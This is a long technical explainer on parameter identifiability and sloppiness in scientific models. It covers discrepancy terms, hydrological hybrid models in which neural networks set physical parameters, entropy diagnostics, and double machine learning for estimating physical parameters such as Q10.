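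Machta and colleagues found something similar in a 13-parameter version of the Ising model, which represents a magnet as a grid of spins that each point up or down. As they observed a sparser and sparser selection of spins, the data remained just as informative about the temperature relative to the magnet's critical point and about the external magnetic field, but became less informative about other combinations of the parameters.

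The hopping and Ising models were not sloppy when observed in full microscopic detail, so sloppiness depends on the experiment as well as the equations. In physics it comes from the large gap between the scale of the parameters and the scale of the observations, but many biological models have no such clear gap. When Gutenkunst and colleagues removed the differences in scale between the concentrations and rate constants in the 48-parameter model by setting them all to one, the eigenvalues still covered five orders of magnitude. They suspect that different combinations of parameters have redundant effects.

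### Equifinality in environmental models

Hydrologists face a closely related problem, which Keith Beven calls equifinality. A model that predicts a river's flow from rainfall may have parameters for how much water the soil can hold and how fast water moves through it. Very different values of these parameters can reproduce the recorded flow about equally well, because a change in one parameter makes up for a change in another.

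In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley proposed a method that keeps many parameter sets instead of choosing the best one. The modeller runs the model with thousands of randomly drawn sets, rejects those that fit the data worse than a threshold, and weights the rest by how well they fit. The range of predictions from the remaining sets indicates the uncertainty. Critics object that this range depends on a threshold and a measure of fit that the modeller chooses, so it need not have the statistical meaning of a confidence interval.

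Equifinality is broader than practical non-identifiability because it also covers models with different equations. Beven doubts that one true parameter set exists when both the model and the data contain errors. In the drug example, by contrast, p and q have true values, and the only difficulty is that blood samples can't separate them.

### Measuring parameters directly

One remedy is to measure each parameter in a separate experiment. Gutenkunst and colleagues calculated how precise these measurements would have to be in the signalling model. Their prediction about Erk involves 24 of the 48 parameters. To make it as precise as Brown and colleagues did by fitting all the parameters together, experimenters would have to measure each of the 24 to within 25 per cent. Even one such measurement in a living cell would be a challenge.

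For about 18 of the 24 parameters, knowing that one only to within a factor of 1,000 would make the predicted range too wide to be useful, even if experimenters measured the other 23 precisely. Fitting works better because it constrains the combinations of parameters that affect the behaviour, even though it leaves the individual values uncertain. This argument is about predictions, so a biochemist who wants to know a reaction rate for its own sake still has good reason to measure it.

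Modellers often take some values from earlier publications and fit the rest, which can hide the problem. Suppose someone with only blood samples fixes p at another study's value of 0.05, when it is really 0.10. The fit will give q = 0.15 with a standard error of 0.002. This estimate looks precise but is 50 per cent too high, because q compensates for the error in p.

### Designing better experiments

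Chis, Banga and Balsa-Canto (2014) argue in *Sloppy models can be identifiable* that sloppiness does not necessarily make a model's parameters impossible to estimate. They examined six sloppy models, including the 48-parameter signalling model, and found that all were at least locally structurally identifiable. They also report that sloppy models can be practically identifiable.

The drug example shows how this is possible. Chis and colleagues count a model as sloppy if its largest eigenvalue is more than about 1,000 times its smallest, and this model qualifies with a ratio of about 2,000. Making both the blood and the urine measurements ten times as precise reduces the standard error of each rate from 0.04 to 0.004 but leaves the ratio unchanged, because the standard errors depend on the absolute size of the eigenvalues and sloppiness depends only on their relative size. *The limitations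 of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016) also calls it incorrect to use "sloppy" as a synonym for practically unidentifiable, and notes that some unidentifiable models are not sloppy.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Gutenkunst and colleagues accept that experiments designed to isolate each parameter would remove the sloppiness. Their finding is strong evidence that sloppiness is common when biologists observe whole systems over time, which is how they usually collect data, but it doesn't show that no experiment could determine the parameters.

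The modeller can use the profile likelihood again to choose a better experiment. The parameter sets along the profile of a poorly determined parameter all fit the existing data acceptably. Wieland and colleagues suggest making the measurement for which these sets give the most different predictions, because it will narrow the parameter's range the most.

Chis and colleagues assume that the model is accurate enough for each parameter to have a unique true value. If the equations are wrong, a better experiment can give a narrow interval around the wrong parameter value, as 91 measurements did in O'Hagan's machine example.

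### Reducing the model

Another option is to keep only the parameter combinations that the data can determine. *Model Reduction by Manifold Boundaries* (Transtrum and Qiu, 2014) does this geometrically. It treats all the predictions from one set of parameter values as a single point. As the parameters vary, the points fill a region, which in a sloppy model is long in a few directions and very thin in the others, like a ribbon. Its edges correspond to extreme cases, such as a rate that goes to zero or infinity. Because the region is so thin, the model at a nearby edge makes almost the same predictions with one parameter fewer.

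The method has four steps:

1. Calculate the Fisher information matrix and find the direction with the smallest eigenvalue.
2. Starting in that direction, follow the straightest path through the region, recalculating as the parameters change, until it reaches an edge.
3. See which parameters are going to zero or infinity there, and take that limit in the equations. This removes one parameter combination.
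4. Fit the simpler model to the predictions of the original, and repeat until any further cut would noticeably change the predictions.

Transtrum and Qiu (2016), in *Bridging Mechanistic and Phenomenological Models of Complex Biological Systems*, demonstrate this on a reaction in which an enzyme binds a molecule at rate k_f, then either releases it at rate k_r or turns it into a product at rate k_c. The data are the amounts of product at three times. At first the least certain direction involves all three rates. Near the edge, k_f and k_r both go to infinity while their ratio stays finite. The rate of production is then

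d[P]/dt = k_c E₀ [S] / (K_d + [S]),  K_d = k_r / k_f

where E₀ is the total amount of enzyme and [S] the concentration of the molecule it acts on. This is the equation that Michaelis and Menten derived by assuming that binding and release are in balance. K_d still has a physical meaning, as the concentration at which half the enzyme is occupied. But the reduced model no longer contains the binding rate itself, because these data say almost nothing about it.

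Transtrum and Qiu (2014) cut the growth-factor model from 48 parameters to 12, and from 15 independent differential equations to 6. The smaller model still fits the same data and makes the same predictions. One of its parameters replaces eight that described a chain of reactions. Unlike an ordinary tuning parameter, it has a formula in terms of the original reaction constants, so a biologist can work out how a mutation that changes one of those constants would alter it.

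How far the model shrinks depends on what the modeller wants to predict:

| Predictions to preserve | Parameters left |
|---|---|
| All the kinds of molecule in the model | 18 |
| The molecules measured in the original experiments | 12 |
| Erk's response to two growth factors | 6 |
| Erk's response to one growth factor | 4 |

Even with the smallest models, such data can't determine the mechanism. Erk's activity rises after the stimulus and then falls back, and two kinds of network can produce this behaviour. In one, the response activates its own suppressor. In the other, the stimulus activates the suppressor without going through the response. Someone who saw only the response could estimate a few parameters well without knowing which mechanism they belonged to.

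The method must start from a reasonably complete mechanistic model whose region of predictions has a suitable hierarchy of edges. Some polynomial models lack this hierarchy because their region of predictions is a smooth ellipsoid with no corners. In the 2016 paper, Transtrum and Qiu report that the path twice strayed from the correct edge while they were reducing the growth-factor model, and they had to guide it by hand. They estimate that the method could handle several hundred parameters.

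### Pruning neural differential equations

A neural differential equation uses a neural network to calculate some or all of the rates of change in a system. Researchers usually choose the network by how well it predicts. *Identifiability-aware neural ordinary differential equations for parsimonious and reliable dynamic modelling* (Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto, 2026) also considers how well the data determine the network's weights. It writes the network as an explicit formula inside the differential equations, so that the Fisher information matrix covers the weights and physical parameters together.

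Their procedure is limited to networks with at least four measurements per parameter. It ranks them by prediction error, by a standard score that penalises extra parameters, and by the largest and median confidence intervals. An optional last step removes weights that are both close to zero and poorly determined, then refits the rest.

In one test, the equation for one variable of a simulated oscillator was known and a network had to learn the equation for the other. The chosen model had 33 parameters. After a fit to a single trajectory, the widest confidence interval extended 881 per cent of the estimate to either side. When the same amount of data was split between two starting points, this fell to 278 per cent, and pruning the model then reduced it to 84 per cent. The more varied data narrowed the interval by more percentage points than pruning did.

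A conventionally chosen network with 881 parameters had errors of 24 and 26 per cent on a new trajectory, while the small model's errors were below 1.5 per cent. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two procedures used different optimisation methods. The large network also had errors of up to 6 per cent on its noise-free training data, which suggests that its training had not found a good solution. Campo-Manzanares and Balsa-Canto report that networks of the same size gave very different results under the two procedures.

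The effect of the data is clearer in a simulated epidemic, where a network had to infer how the transmission rate changed over time from only the number of infected people. The widest interval was 474 per cent with 80 measurements of one outbreak, and 17 per cent with 40 measurements from each of two outbreaks that began with different numbers of susceptible and infected people.

A narrow interval doesn't give a network weight a physical meaning. Swapping two neurons in the same layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so the data can't determine which neuron has which weights. Alsammani notes that adding a network to the physical equations does not remove their structural non-identifiability, and it can make further physical parameters unidentifiable.

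The transmission rate has a physical meaning, although the weights that produce it have none. The 8-parameter model recovered how the rate changed over time with an error of 0.16 per cent. A conventional model with 34 parameters fitted the infections to within about 1 per cent, but its error in the transmission rate was 20 per cent.

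## How a flexible component takes over from the physical part

As in the simulated epidemic, a model can fit its data well despite a large error in a physical quantity. This can happen whenever a modeller attaches a flexible component to physical equations. The simplest case is a physical model with a free function added to its output.

### The discrepancy term

In 2001, the statisticians Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed a way to calibrate a simulator whose equations are known to be imperfect. They wrote each observation as

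y = f(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε

where f is the physical model with parameters θ, and ε is noise. The function δ is the discrepancy term, which represents whatever the physical model leaves out. The modeller estimates θ and δ together.

The method is Bayesian, so the modeller starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing which values seem plausible before seeing the data, and uses the data to update it to a posterior. The prior for δ is usually a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The modeller chooses the function's typical size and how quickly it can vary, and usually sets the prior mean to zero.

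Without the term, the physical parameters absorb the errors in the equations, as β does when a straight line represents O'Hagan's machine. Ranftl, Rolf and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics*, recommend adding the term when the misfit varies smoothly with the experimental conditions, but warn that it can make the parameters hard to identify.

For any value of θ, the correction δ(x) = r(x) − f(x, θ) makes the model fit the real curve r(x) perfectly.

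Unlimited data would therefore determine the sum of the two parts but not how to divide it between them. O'Hagan (2014) gives this proof in *Inverting an Imperfect Model*, a critique of the method he helped invent. In his machine, β can be 0.65 with a correction of −0.43 at an effort of 4, or 0.5 with a correction of +0.17 at the same effort. It can also be zero, with a correction that reproduces the entire curve. According to *Variational Calibration of Computer Models* (2018), statisticians had already raised the problem in the published discussion of the 2001 paper.

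The prior does distinguish between these possibilities, because a zero-mean Gaussian process makes small corrections more probable than large ones. The posterior therefore favours values of θ for which the physical model needs little correction. These are usually close to the pseudo-true value, and there is no reason to expect the true value to be among them.

### The simple machine with a free correction

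O'Hagan estimated β again with a Gaussian process added to the straight line. With the line alone, more data had narrowed the posterior around a wrong value. The new posterior was much wider and didn't narrow with more data, but it still missed the true value of 0.65.

A calculation that is not in O'Hagan's talk shows the prior's role more clearly. Suppose the modeller assumes that the correction has typical size s, and that its values at two efforts a distance d apart have correlation e^(−d). With no prior preference for any β and unlimited measurements between 0 and 4, the posterior for β has mean 0.554 and standard deviation 0.22s. The data can't reduce this uncertainty further, because s is part of the modeller's assumptions.

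When β has its true value of 0.65, the true correction has a typical size of 0.2. If the modeller correctly sets s = 0.2, the 95 per cent interval for β runs from 0.47 to 0.64 and just misses the true value. It misses because the true correction is negative at every effort above zero and keeps growing, whereas the prior treats positive and negative corrections as equally likely. With s = 0.5, the interval runs from 0.34 to 0.77, which includes the true value but is too wide to be much use. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) states the general result that the prior for the discrepancy can affect the parameter estimates however much data the modeller collects.

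Predictions within the range of the data are much better. O'Hagan took measurements at efforts of up to 4, and the prediction at 1.5 was accurate and improved with more data. This is why many researchers, according to the same review, still consider the method a gold standard for interpolation.

At an effort of 6, outside the measured range, more data did not improve the prediction. O'Hagan judged this prediction acceptable but found that predictions get worse at higher efforts. Far from the data, the correction returns to its average of zero, leaving only the physical model. At an effort of 20, for example, the real machine does 6.5 units of work, but a straight line with β = 0.554 predicts 11.1.

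The true β would do even worse, since it gives a prediction of 0.65 × 20 = 13. The true value of a physical parameter is wanted partly because it should extrapolate better than a tuning parameter. In the machine it doesn't, because the equation leaves out friction. Extrapolation also needs a good account of the discrepancy outside the range of the data, which O'Hagan calls "seriously challenging".

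Knowledge about the shape of the correction can help to recover β. O'Hagan imposed four conditions on the Gaussian process:

- δ(0) = 0, because zero effort produces zero work.
- δ′(0) = 0, because there are no losses at very low effort.
- δ′(0.5) < 0 and δ′(1.5) < 0, because the losses grow with effort.

The condition δ′(0) = 0 makes β identifiable, because the correction can no longer contribute to the slope at zero and that slope has to equal β. The data still contain little information about that slope, so the conditions at 0.5 and 1.5 help by ruling out corrections that rise there. *Considering discrepancy when calibrating a mechanistic electrophysiology model* reports that a posterior that includes this kind of knowledge represents the uncertainty about β more accurately, but that modellers often lack such knowledge in realistic problems.

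Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, instead make the parameter identifiable by fixing the average of the correction in advance. If nothing is known about the average, they suggest zero. In the machine, setting the average between 0 and 4 to zero would give β = 0.575, while recovering the true value requires an average of −0.15. Choosing that number would require already knowing a good deal about the friction. Li and Xiong acknowledge that each choice of average defines the parameter differently.

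A second kind of measurement also provides information. If a parameter affects several outputs, the discrepancy term has to compensate for a wrong value in all of them at once. *Posterior Geometry and Identifiability in Multi-Response Bayesian Calibration* (2026) notes that this reduces the confusion between parameters and discrepancy. In its study of a lithium-ion battery, the measurements constrained some parameters strongly and others only weakly.

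### Potassium channels in heart cells

The electrophysiology study tested several discrepancy terms on a more realistic problem. It used simulated data, so the correct equations were known.

Its first example shows why a modeller would want a discrepancy term. The researchers simulated the electrical activity of a heart cell with one published model and fitted eight parameters of a closely related model to the simulated data. The fit was excellent, and the fitted model also accurately predicted the cell's activity at a faster heart rate. They then simulated a drug that blocks 75 per cent of one potassium current. The drug should have lengthened each electrical pulse modestly, but in the fitted model the cell never returned to its resting voltage. None of the eight parameters was close to its true value, although the posterior for each was very narrow.

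The second example concerns the current through a single type of potassium channel. The data came from one set of equations, with added noise of 25 picoamperes. The researchers fitted a different set of equations, with nine parameters, to the current produced by a voltage that followed a pattern of sine waves. They then used the fitted equations to predict the current under a staircase of voltage steps and a series of simulated heartbeats.

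They compared four treatments of the misfit. The first ignored discrepancy and assumed independent noise. The second added a Gaussian process that depended on time, and the third added one that depended on the voltage and the probability that the channel was open. The fourth used an autoregressive moving-average model, in which each error is correlated with the errors just before it. The table gives the typical error of each in picoamperes. The last column gives the error of the fitted physical equations without the correction.

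| Treatment of the misfit | Sine waves (calibration) | Staircase | Heartbeats | Staircase, physical equations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 39.4 | 68.1 | 59.6 | 68.1 |
| Gaussian process in time | 25.7 | 109.4 | 90.4 | 106.1 |
| Gaussian process in voltage and opening | 29.3 | 76.6 | 61.3 | 80.5 |
| Correlated errors | 45.0 | 104.9 | 85.7 | 102.9 |

The Gaussian process in time reduced the calibration error almost to the level of the noise, but increased the error on the staircase from 68.1 to 109.4. This happened partly because the process had learned what was missing at each moment of the sine-wave experiment, and it added the same pattern to an experiment with different voltages. According to the study, this pattern is the only cause of a wobble in the predicted current about seven seconds into the staircase.

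Removing the correction barely helps, however, because the physical equations alone then have an error of 106.1, compared with 68.1 when the researchers fitted them without any correction. The flexible term had therefore worsened the physical parameters. The study also found that the choice of discrepancy term could shift the parameters' posteriors considerably.

A correction that depends on voltage and channel opening is more likely to work in a new experiment, because the same combinations can occur again. It predicted one feature of the staircase current that the physical equations missed, although its overall error was still slightly higher than with no correction. For another incorrect model, with 13 parameters, it gave the best predictions of the four treatments, but there too the study could not fully separate what the equations explained from what the correction explained. The treatment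 with correlated errors predicted poorly on average, but its uncertainty estimates were more realistic.

### Daily parameters for a river model

A hybrid model can also let the flexible part set the physical parameters. This seems more restrictive than a free correction, because every prediction must still pass through the physical equations. Feng and colleagues built such a model for rivers in the United States in 2022, but warned that it might come to behave like a neural network with little physical meaning.

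*To bucket or not to bucket?* (Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 669 river basins in Great Britain. The physical part was the Simple Hydrological Model, which represents a basin as five connected stores of water: one for snow, one for soil, and three that release water to the river at different speeds. Eight parameters control how water moves between the stores and into the river. Hydrologists normally fit these once for each basin and then keep them fixed.

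In the hybrid, a long short-term memory network (LSTM) set all eight parameters anew each day. An LSTM carries internal states from one day to the next, so it can take past weather into account. The network received rainfall, temperature and potential evaporation, along with 22 fixed characteristics of each basin. The researchers trained it only on river flow, using data from 1980 to 1997, and tested it on data from 1998 to 2008.

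They measured accuracy by the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency,

NSE = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of the observed flow from its mean)

An efficiency of 1 means a perfect prediction, and 0 is the score for always predicting the mean flow. Across the basins, the median efficiency was 0.87 for the network alone, 0.84 for the hybrid, and 0.76 for the water model with fixed parameters.

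To find out how much the physical part contributed, the researchers replaced it with two worse models. One was a single bucket that fills with rain and drains at a rate proportional to its contents. In the other, which was deliberately absurd, rain first entered the groundwater store, then moved up through an intermediate store into the soil, and only from there reached the river.

| Physical part | Median NSE with fixed parameters | Median NSE with daily parameters from the network |
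|---|---|---|
| Sensible model | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Single bucket | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Absurd model | 0.51 | 0.80 |

With the network's help, the bucket predicted slightly better than the sensible model. In 60 per cent of the basins, even the absurd hybrid did better than the sensible model with fixed parameters. The pattern was the same in 60 basins with little human influence on the flow, where the hybrids' median efficiencies were 0.87 for the sensible model, 0.88 for the bucket and 0.82 for the absurd model.

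The equation of the bucket explains how this is possible. If the bucket contains S millimetres of water, the daily flow is

Q = S / k

where k is a recession parameter, the number of days it would take to empty the bucket at the current rate. Suppose the bucket contains 50 millimetres. A flow of 2 millimetres then requires k = 25, and a flow of 5 millimetres requires k = 10. If k can change every day, some value of k will produce almost any flow, so the daily parameter is a discrepancy term in another form. The network still has to learn from the weather what the flow should be, but the network alone could already do that with an efficiency of 0.87.

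The network could vary k only between 1 and 500 days, and the bucket could not release more water than it contained. The absurd model had tighter constraints. During training, the recession parameters of its first two stores fell to their lower limits, so water passed through these stores as quickly as the limits allowed. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues suggest that wider limits might have improved the model's predictions further.

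They conclude that hydrologists should not use flow predictions from such hybrids to decide which physical model is better. The efficiencies of the three models ranged from 0.51 to 0.76 with fixed parameters, but only from 0.80 to 0.86 with daily parameters, where the bucket model had the highest efficiency.

### Soil moisture as a test of the internal states

Supporters of hybrid models point out that the physical part calculates quantities that nobody trained it to predict. The Simple Hydrological Model, for example, tracks the amount of water in the soil. If this amount agrees with independent data, the model's soil water store may still represent real soil water.

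Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the soil store in each model with ERA5-Land, a dataset that reconstructs past soil moisture from weather records. The median correlation was 0.86 for the sensible hybrid, though it was trained only on river flow, but it was nearly as high for the absurd model (0.85) and the single bucket (0.82).

A high correlation with ERA5-Land soil moisture is weak evidence that a model's physical structure is right. Soil moisture depends strongly on rainfall and evaporation, and all the models received both as inputs. Any store that fills when it rains and empties in dry weather will follow soil moisture to some extent. ERA5-Land is also the output of a model, so even a perfect correlation with it would not show agreement with measurements in the ground.

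Soil moisture can also be recovered without a physical part. In 2022, Lees and colleagues trained an LSTM to predict flow in the same basins, then trained a probe, a small separate model, to predict soil moisture from the LSTM's internal states. The probe's median correlation with ERA5-Land was 0.90, and it did better than the hybrid mainly in the basins where both were less accurate.

The comparison isn't entirely equal, because the probe needs some soil-moisture data for training and the hybrid needs none. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues accept that this advantage of the hybrid is often small, since a probe can be as simple as a linear model and may need few examples. They found no evidence that adding the stores was considerably better than using a network alone.

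### Entropy as a measure of the network's activity

Álvarez Chaves, Acuña Espinoza and colleagues (2026), in *When physics gets in the way*, propose measuring how much a network's internal states vary to see how much it is compensating for errors in the physical equations, which prediction accuracy can't show. When the equations are correct, constant parameters are enough and the network has little to adjust, but it has to keep changing the parameters to make up for equations that are wrong.

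Their measure of variation is entropy,

H = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx

where p is the probability density of the values. A quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an entropy of 0. If it covers only a tenth of that range, its entropy is −2.3, and as it approaches a constant, the entropy goes to minus infinity.

Álvarez Chaves and colleagues first calculated the entropy of the daily parameters, but this made it hard to compare different physical models. Adding a parameter that hardly changes lowers the joint entropy, so a useless parameter could improve a model's score. They therefore used the network's hidden states, the numbers from which it calculates the parameters. All the networks in a comparison have the same number of hidden states, and each state lies between −1 and 1. Each day's states form a point in a space with one dimension per state, and the researchers estimated the entropy from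 the distances between neighbouring points.

They tested the idea on simulated rivers with a known equation. Real rainfall and evaporation records fed a single store with the outflow

Q = S^β / k

with β = 1.2 and k = 24, and a third parameter, α = 0.8, scaled the evaporation. When the hybrid contained this same equation, the network recovered all three values and kept them almost constant.

The next hybrid replaced the curved relationship with a linear one, Q = S/k, and added a threshold above which water overflowed. It still predicted the flow almost perfectly, but k now rose when the flow was low and fell when it was high. To reproduce the curved relationship, Q = S^1.2/24, k must equal 24/S^0.2, which is about 15 when the store contains 10 units of water and 9.6 when it contains 100. The entropy of the hidden states was higher than with the correct equation, and higher still in a hybrid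 with two linear stores.

Physical equations make the prediction easier if their entropy is lower than that of a network alone, and harder if it is higher. In the simulated examples, the entropy was lower for every physical part that contained the true relationship and higher for every one that lacked it.

Encouragingly, when the researchers added an unnecessary threshold to the correct equation, the network set it to zero and again recovered the true values of the other parameters. But these simulated data contained no noise, and the researchers expect different parameter values to fit equally well more often in real basins.

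For the real basins, they retrained the sensible, bucket and absurd models from the 2024 study with a slightly different procedure. The network alone had the lowest entropy in 91 per cent of the 671 basins. Its median entropy was −151, compared with −128 for the absurd hybrid, −113 for the sensible one and −111 for the bucket. The sensible hybrid had the lowest entropy in only eight basins. So in most basins, the physical equations seem to have made the network's task harder.

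The comparison has two weaknesses. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues acknowledge that the real models, unlike the simulated ones, did not all predict equally well. The measure also depends on the scale of the hidden states. Halving all 64 states in one of these networks would lower its entropy by 64 × log 2, or about 44, and larger weights in the output layer could largely compensate for the smaller states. The gap between the network alone and the bucket hybrid is only 40, so some of it could reflect a difference in scale rather than activity.

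Low entropy doesn't show that the physics is right either. The absurd model had the lowest median entropy of the three hybrids because the network could easily turn it into something else. In another experiment, the researchers ran each water model with fixed parameters and gave its output to an LSTM as additional input. Only the absurd model's output clearly reduced the entropy, and it did so in nearly 80 per cent of the basins.

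### How the network bypassed whole stores

The daily parameters provide the clearest evidence. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues examined basin 73014, where the absurd hybrid had the lowest entropy of all the models, including the network alone. With fixed parameters, the hybrid's three stores delayed and smoothed the rainfall too much. With daily parameters, the network removed most of this effect.

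The water level in the groundwater store became almost constant. The store's outflow is the amount of water in it divided by a recession parameter, so the network could adjust that parameter until the outflow matched the inflow, and water then passed through as though the store were not there.

The soil store has a maximum capacity, and any water above it flows out immediately. The network kept this capacity almost equal to the amount of water already in the soil, so new water overflowed at once. The capacity averaged 83.5 millimetres in the hybrid and 398.6 millimetres in the model with fixed parameters. Someone who interpreted the capacity as a property of the soil would get very different values from the two models, and the hybrid's value would also change from day to day.

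The resulting model behaved like a single store with a short delay, although its diagram still showed three stores. Álvarez Chaves and colleagues see some promise in this because the network found a simpler structure that might be physically reasonable. A hydrologist could try to write that structure down and test it as a model with fixed parameters.

In the same basin, the network also changed the internal pathways of the sensible model. It stopped using the groundwater store and sent most of the water through the store for fast flow. The model with fixed parameters already predicted this river well, and the hybrid's predictions were only slightly better, so comparing the two predicted flows would have given little reason to suspect the change. Guthke, Álvarez Chaves and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-constrained or physics-ignored?*, therefore consider it risky to call such a model interpretable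 merely because it includes physical equations.

In another version, the network controlled only one parameter, an exponent that determines how much water leaves the soil, while the other seven stayed fixed. This version predicted only slightly better than the model with no daily parameters, and its entropy was higher than when the network controlled all eight. Most of the hybrid's gain in accuracy therefore depended on letting many parameters vary.

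### Where the physical part still worked

The network can override a physical model, but it does not always do so. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues compared the soil store in the sensible hybrid with the same store in the model with fixed parameters, and found a median correlation of 0.96. The network had improved the flow predictions while barely changing how soil moisture rose and fell.

This is better evidence than the correlation with ERA5-Land because it compares the store directly with the model it came from. But shared weather could still explain part of the agreement, and the study gives no equivalent figure for the absurd model. The result is also compatible with the bypass in basin 73014, since 0.96 is a median over all basins and describes only the soil store.

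The hybrid still had to conserve water, and in some basins this physical constraint made its predictions worse. Its efficiency was below zero in 44 basins, compared with 3 for the network alone. Of these 44, 37 were also the worst basins for the model with fixed parameters, which suggests errors in the rainfall or evaporation data. A network alone can learn to predict more water than the rainfall record contains, but a hybrid that conserves water can't.

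The parameters themselves varied in a more orderly way in some basins than in others. In the sensible model, the water leaving the soil is

outflow = inflow × (water in the soil / soil capacity)^β

If the soil contains 60 millimetres and β is 2, lowering the capacity from 100 to 80 millimetres raises the outflow from 36 to 56 per cent of the inflow. In basin 15016, the network lowered the capacity and β in wet periods and raised them in dry ones. The groundwater store also drained more slowly in dry seasons, which is consistent with water moving less easily through dry soil.

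In basin 9002, most parameters fluctuated rapidly. Letting the parameters vary daily had raised the efficiency there from 0.73 to 0.90, four times the improvement in basin 15016. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues attribute the fluctuations to processes that the water model lacks, since the network can affect the flow only through the parameters.

Even the seasonal pattern in basin 15016 is hard to interpret as a measurement of the soil. A soil's capacity to hold water should not fall every winter and recover every summer, so the daily value must partly represent something else that changes with the seasons. Acuña Espinoza and colleagues ask whether daily parameters compromise the physical interpretation of the model, and they answer "partially".

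## When a parameter keeps its meaning inside a flexible model

A physical parameter can keep its meaning next to a function of any flexibility, provided the function can't imitate the parameter's effect. Econometricians often use a model of this kind, which they call partially linear:

y = θd + g(x) + noise

Here θ is the parameter of interest, d is the measured quantity it multiplies, and g is an unknown function of other measurements x. The noise has mean zero at every value of d and x. g can have any shape, and a neural network with millions of weights could represent it.

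Suppose two measurements have the same x, but d is higher by 2 in one of them. Since g(x) is the same in both, it cancels in the difference, and y differs by 2θ on average. With enough pairs like this, we could determine θ without knowing g.

### Estimating the parameter from residuals

Exact repeats of x are rare, so the usual method works with averages. Let m(x) be the average of d at a given x, and ℓ(x) the average of y. Averaging both sides of the model gives ℓ(x) = θm(x) + g(x). Subtracting this from the model removes g:

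y − ℓ(x) = θ(d − m(x)) + noise

The differences on the two sides are called residuals, and θ is the slope that relates them:

θ = average of (d − m(x))(y − ℓ(x)) / average of (d − m(x))²

This is the same subtraction that isolates one coefficient in a linear regression, with curves in place of straight lines. The denominator is the variation in d left after accounting for x. If it is above zero, enough data will determine θ, however flexible g is. The standard error of θ grows as this variation shrinks, as in the earlier regressions on x, x² and x³.

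In O'Hagan's machine with a free correction, y = βx + δ(x), β multiplies x, which is also the input of the flexible function δ. Predicting x from itself leaves residuals of zero, so the formula for β becomes 0/0, which is another way to see why β was not identifiable. The river hybrids had a similar problem, because the network that set the daily parameters received the same weather records that determined how much water was in the stores.

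If the machine's losses depended on its temperature t and not on effort, the model would be y = βx + g(t), and an engineer could find β by trying several efforts at each temperature.

### Double machine learning

In practice m and ℓ are unknown, and a modeller has to estimate them. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, show how to do this with machine learning without spoiling the estimate of θ. The procedure has four steps:

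1. Split the data into two halves. On the first half, train one model to predict y from x and another to predict d from x.
2. On the second half, subtract these predictions from the measured y and d.
3. Calculate θ from the two sets of residuals with the formula above.
4. Swap the halves, repeat the procedure, and average the two estimates.

It would be simpler to train a model of g, subtract its predictions from y, and regress the remainder on d, but this would bias the estimated effect of d. Machine-learning methods deliberately limit their flexibility to reduce variance, for example by shrinking their predictions towards zero. This biases the estimate of g, and the estimated effect of d then includes whatever part of g the model missed.

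For example, let y = d + x + noise, so that θ = 1 and g(x) = x, and let d = x + v, where x and v are independent and each has mean zero and variance 1. If the learning method shrinks every function it estimates by 10 per cent, the simple approach gives θ = 1.05 even with unlimited data, while using the residuals gives 1.01. If the shrinkage is only 1 per cent, the first error is 10 times smaller, at 0.005, and the second is about 100 times smaller, at 0.0001.

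The second error falls so quickly because it depends on products of the errors in the two learned functions. Statisticians call this insensitivity to small errors Neyman orthogonality. It matters because the error in a function learned by a flexible method usually shrinks more slowly than the standard error of θ, which shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2). The simple approach therefore leaves a bias that eventually becomes much larger than the standard error. With residuals, the bias becomes negligible relative to the standard error if the errors in both functions shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

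Splitting the data protects the estimate of θ from overfitting. A model flexible enough to pass through every measurement would leave zero residuals on its training data, so θ could not be calculated from them. Milder overfitting is harder to notice. Chernozhukov and colleagues construct an estimate of g that is almost as accurate as a correctly specified formula, but whose small errors follow the noise in each measurement. When they use the same data for both stages, the estimate of θ is clearly biased, and splitting the data removes the bias. Swapping the halves lets every measurement contribute to the estimate of θ.

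The meaning of θ depends on two assumptions. The first is that no unmeasured variable influences both d and y. If one does, its effect becomes part of the estimate, and more data won't remove it. The second is that d has the same effect at every x. *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning* (2024) points out that the coefficient still has a useful interpretation if the additive form is wrong. If the effect of d varies with x, for instance, the residual formula gives an average of the effects, with more weight on values of x where d varies more. Ordinary linear regression doesn't guarantee such an average without strong linearity assumptions.

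### How temperature affects respiration

Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Hybrid Modeling with Double Machine Learning*, applied the method to the carbon dioxide that the organisms in an ecosystem release. A common model of this respiration is

R = R_b(x) × Q₁₀^((T − T_ref)/10)

where T is the air temperature, T_ref is a fixed reference temperature, and R_b is the base respiration, which depends on other conditions. The physical parameter Q₁₀ is the factor by which respiration increases when the temperature rises by 10 degrees. Taking logarithms turns this into a partially linear model, with log Q₁₀ as θ and (T − T_ref)/10 as d.

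They first used simulated respiration with a true Q₁₀ of 1.5 and real temperatures from a measuring station at Neustift, Austria. The base respiration depended only on the season. Temperature also follows the seasons, but any given time of year has warmer and colder days, so the season does not explain all of its variation.

When a neural network for the base respiration received only seasonal inputs, the estimates of Q₁₀ approached 1.5 as the data grew. This happened with both double machine learning and ordinary training, which fits the network and Q₁₀ together, but double machine learning needed less data. The difference was greater when the researchers added dropout, which randomly disables connections during training to limit overfitting. Ordinary training then overestimated Q₁₀ considerably in small datasets, while double machine learning was hardly affected.

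Cohrs and colleagues then also gave the network temperature as an input. The network could multiply the base respiration by c^((T − T_ref)/10) for any positive c, and dividing Q₁₀ by c would leave every prediction unchanged. With ordinary training and no dropout, the average estimate was between 2.1 and 2.3 at every sample size, and the spread hardly narrowed with more data. The limited range of these estimates might lead a researcher who saw nothing else to take them for a real measurement. According to Cohrs and colleagues, the range came only from the starting value of Q₁₀, the network's built-in tendencies and the first steps of training.

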